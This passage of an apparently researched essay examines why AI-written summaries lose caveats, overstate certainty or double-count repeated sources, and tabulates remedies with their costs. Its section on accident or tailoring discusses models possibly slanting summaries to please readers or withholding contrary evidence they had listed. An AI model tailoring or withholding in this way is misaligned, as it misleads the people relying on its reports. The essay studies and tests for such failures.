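Rewarding a model for writing useful summaries could lead it to invent content. *MaxIM* (2026) considers a system that is rewarded when someone can predict the right answer from its summary. Many texts would allow this, including invented ones, so the reward alone does not keep the summary faithful to the source. This argument is theoretical and doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

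Sometimes the caveats are already missing from the text the model is given. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, asked the OpenAI model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly each of about 14,000 articles claimed its main result. In six of the eight journals, the claims were weakest in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract, which is often the only part that is free to read. The two exceptions covered the humanities and the social sciences. The model had the full article each time, so Thelwall did not test whether a model given only the abstract would write too confidently. But such a model could hardly pass on a doubt that the abstract left out. Readers of Harith's report were in the same position, because Defense HUMINT had left out the debriefer's suspicions.

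Another cause is missing records of where reports came from, at least for models that can use such records. When Metales and colleagues added a table showing that three reprints came from the same wire story, without explaining how to use it, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1% of the false claims instead of 76%, while phi4's rate barely changed. Such records are not always enough, since GPT-5.5 could work out which of the medical papers shared a trial and still counted them separately.

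### Accident or tailoring

All of these causes could remove caveats by accident. A model might also tailor a summary to what its reader seems to want, or withhold material that it has identified as important, and the result could look the same as an accidental omission. The inquiries into Iraq had similar difficulty telling honest error from the wish to please policymakers.

Belem and colleagues came closest to separating these explanations. They prompted models to state whether they supported or opposed each scientific claim, and how certainly, then compared the answers with the changes in wording. If the wording were slanted toward the models' stated views, claims they supported should have become stronger and the others weaker. The researchers found almost no relationship (a correlation of about −0.1, where 0 means none). This is evidence against that kind of slant, but it does not test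 whether wording shifts toward what would please a reader.

Lee and colleagues found that some models' summaries tended to push decisions in a positive direction and others' in a negative one. Any two of the four models they compared led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Such a tilt is systematic, but it could come from which details a model tends to include, so it does not show that the model was pursuing an aim.

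*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) reports more troubling evidence. Models first listed the evidence for and against a claim, then gave a verdict. When the evidence conflicted but a model still chose one side, its own list usually included evidence for the other. This happened less often with the two open-weight models, whose files anyone can download (27 of 58 such cases for one and 13 of 37 for the other). Where a model had listed the contrary evidence, it had not overlooked it. But it may have failed to use what it had written, as GPT-5.5 did with the medical papers, so this does not prove deliberate withholding.

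A better test would be to give a model the same document many times and change only what it was told about the reader. If the model dropped caveats mainly when the reader would not welcome them, it would be tailoring its summaries. Equal rates for a minister who wanted a war and one who opposed it would mean the omissions were probably accidental.

### What the remedies achieve and cost

| Remedy | Result | Cost or limit |
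|---|---|---|
| Ask for the caveats and comparisons that give each point its meaning (Lee and colleagues) | Flips fell from 31.5% to 21.2% for filings and from 24.9% to 22.1% for calls | $8.06 instead of $6.69 for the filings; no extra cost for the calls |
| Have a model check two such summaries against the source and choose one (Lee and colleagues) | Flips fell to 19.5% and 19.9% | $9.07 for the filings and $7.52 for the calls |
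| Tell the model to preserve meaning and certainty and invent nothing (Belem and colleagues) | Changes in certainty fell from 51% to 40% of paraphrases and from 64% to 42% of news versions | About 40% still changed, though no longer mostly upwards |
| Show the model only one report from each group of copies (Metales and colleagues) | False claims accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for phi4 and from 56–62% to 7% for Llama 3.2 | The models also accepted fewer true claims: 2.4 points fewer for phi4, 10 for Llama |
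| Label each paper's trial and tell the model to group evidence by trial (Krishna and colleagues) | GPT-5.5's double counting fell from 4 in 5 attempts to none, in two cases | Mixed results with other models |
| Retrain the model to resist repetition (Schuster and colleagues) | The effect of repetition fell by up to 79% | The model kept at least 72.5% of its original preferences between sources |

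In the audit that Lee and colleagues devised, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary. Another model looks for points on which the two differ and searches the original for the relevant passages, making at least four such checks. It marks each claim as supported, unclear or overclaiming, notes what each summary missed, and picks the one that overclaims less. It may not edit either summary, because in early trials its edits tended to separate claims from their context again.

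Most of the benefit came from asking for context. The audit improved results further, but by too little to rule out chance. It raised the cost per filing from two cents to about three. A bigger obstacle than cost for an intelligence agency is that the audit needs the original text, which the BND withheld in Curveball's case.

Lee and colleagues also tested their audited summaries in a commercial system that forecasts share returns. By the system's own measure, its forecasts were 8.3% better with these summaries than with the full documents, and 23.8% better than with ordinary summaries. If that result holds elsewhere, a good summary can support a decision better than the full document. Several of the researchers work for companies that could profit from such a product.

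Checking one model's work with another has limits too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially when they are more accurate or come from the same developer. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) describes a test by Kohli in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. An agency that asked nine models to check a summary could easily overestimate how reliable the check was.

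Removing copies works only if software can find them. The text-matching tool that Metales and colleagues used caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of those that an AI model had reworded. They added a second test, which checks whether a later report names any people, places or organisations that the earlier one does not. It caught most of the AI rewrites, but only 17% of the news stories that journalists had written from a shared source.

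Peters and Chin-Yee suggested lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choice is. But when Belem and colleagues removed the randomness entirely, changes in certainty became more common. The two teams measured different faults, so lowering the temperature might reduce overgeneralising while making the wording more confident.

Telling a model to count each source only once can do harm. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave four recent models puzzles in which two sources made three reports each. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how much reports from the same source tended to share errors, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer.

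In some puzzles, each report was a new observation with an independent chance of error, so all six deserved full weight. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got these almost exactly right without help. When the researchers told them to use only the earliest report from each source, they discarded four good reports and missed the right probability by about 21 percentage points (root-mean-square error). The same instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5 worse on these puzzles but better on those in which the later reports only repeated the first.

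An agency would therefore have to test such an instruction on the model it used, and test it again whenever it changed models. Shao and colleagues' tests of all four models cost $99.45.
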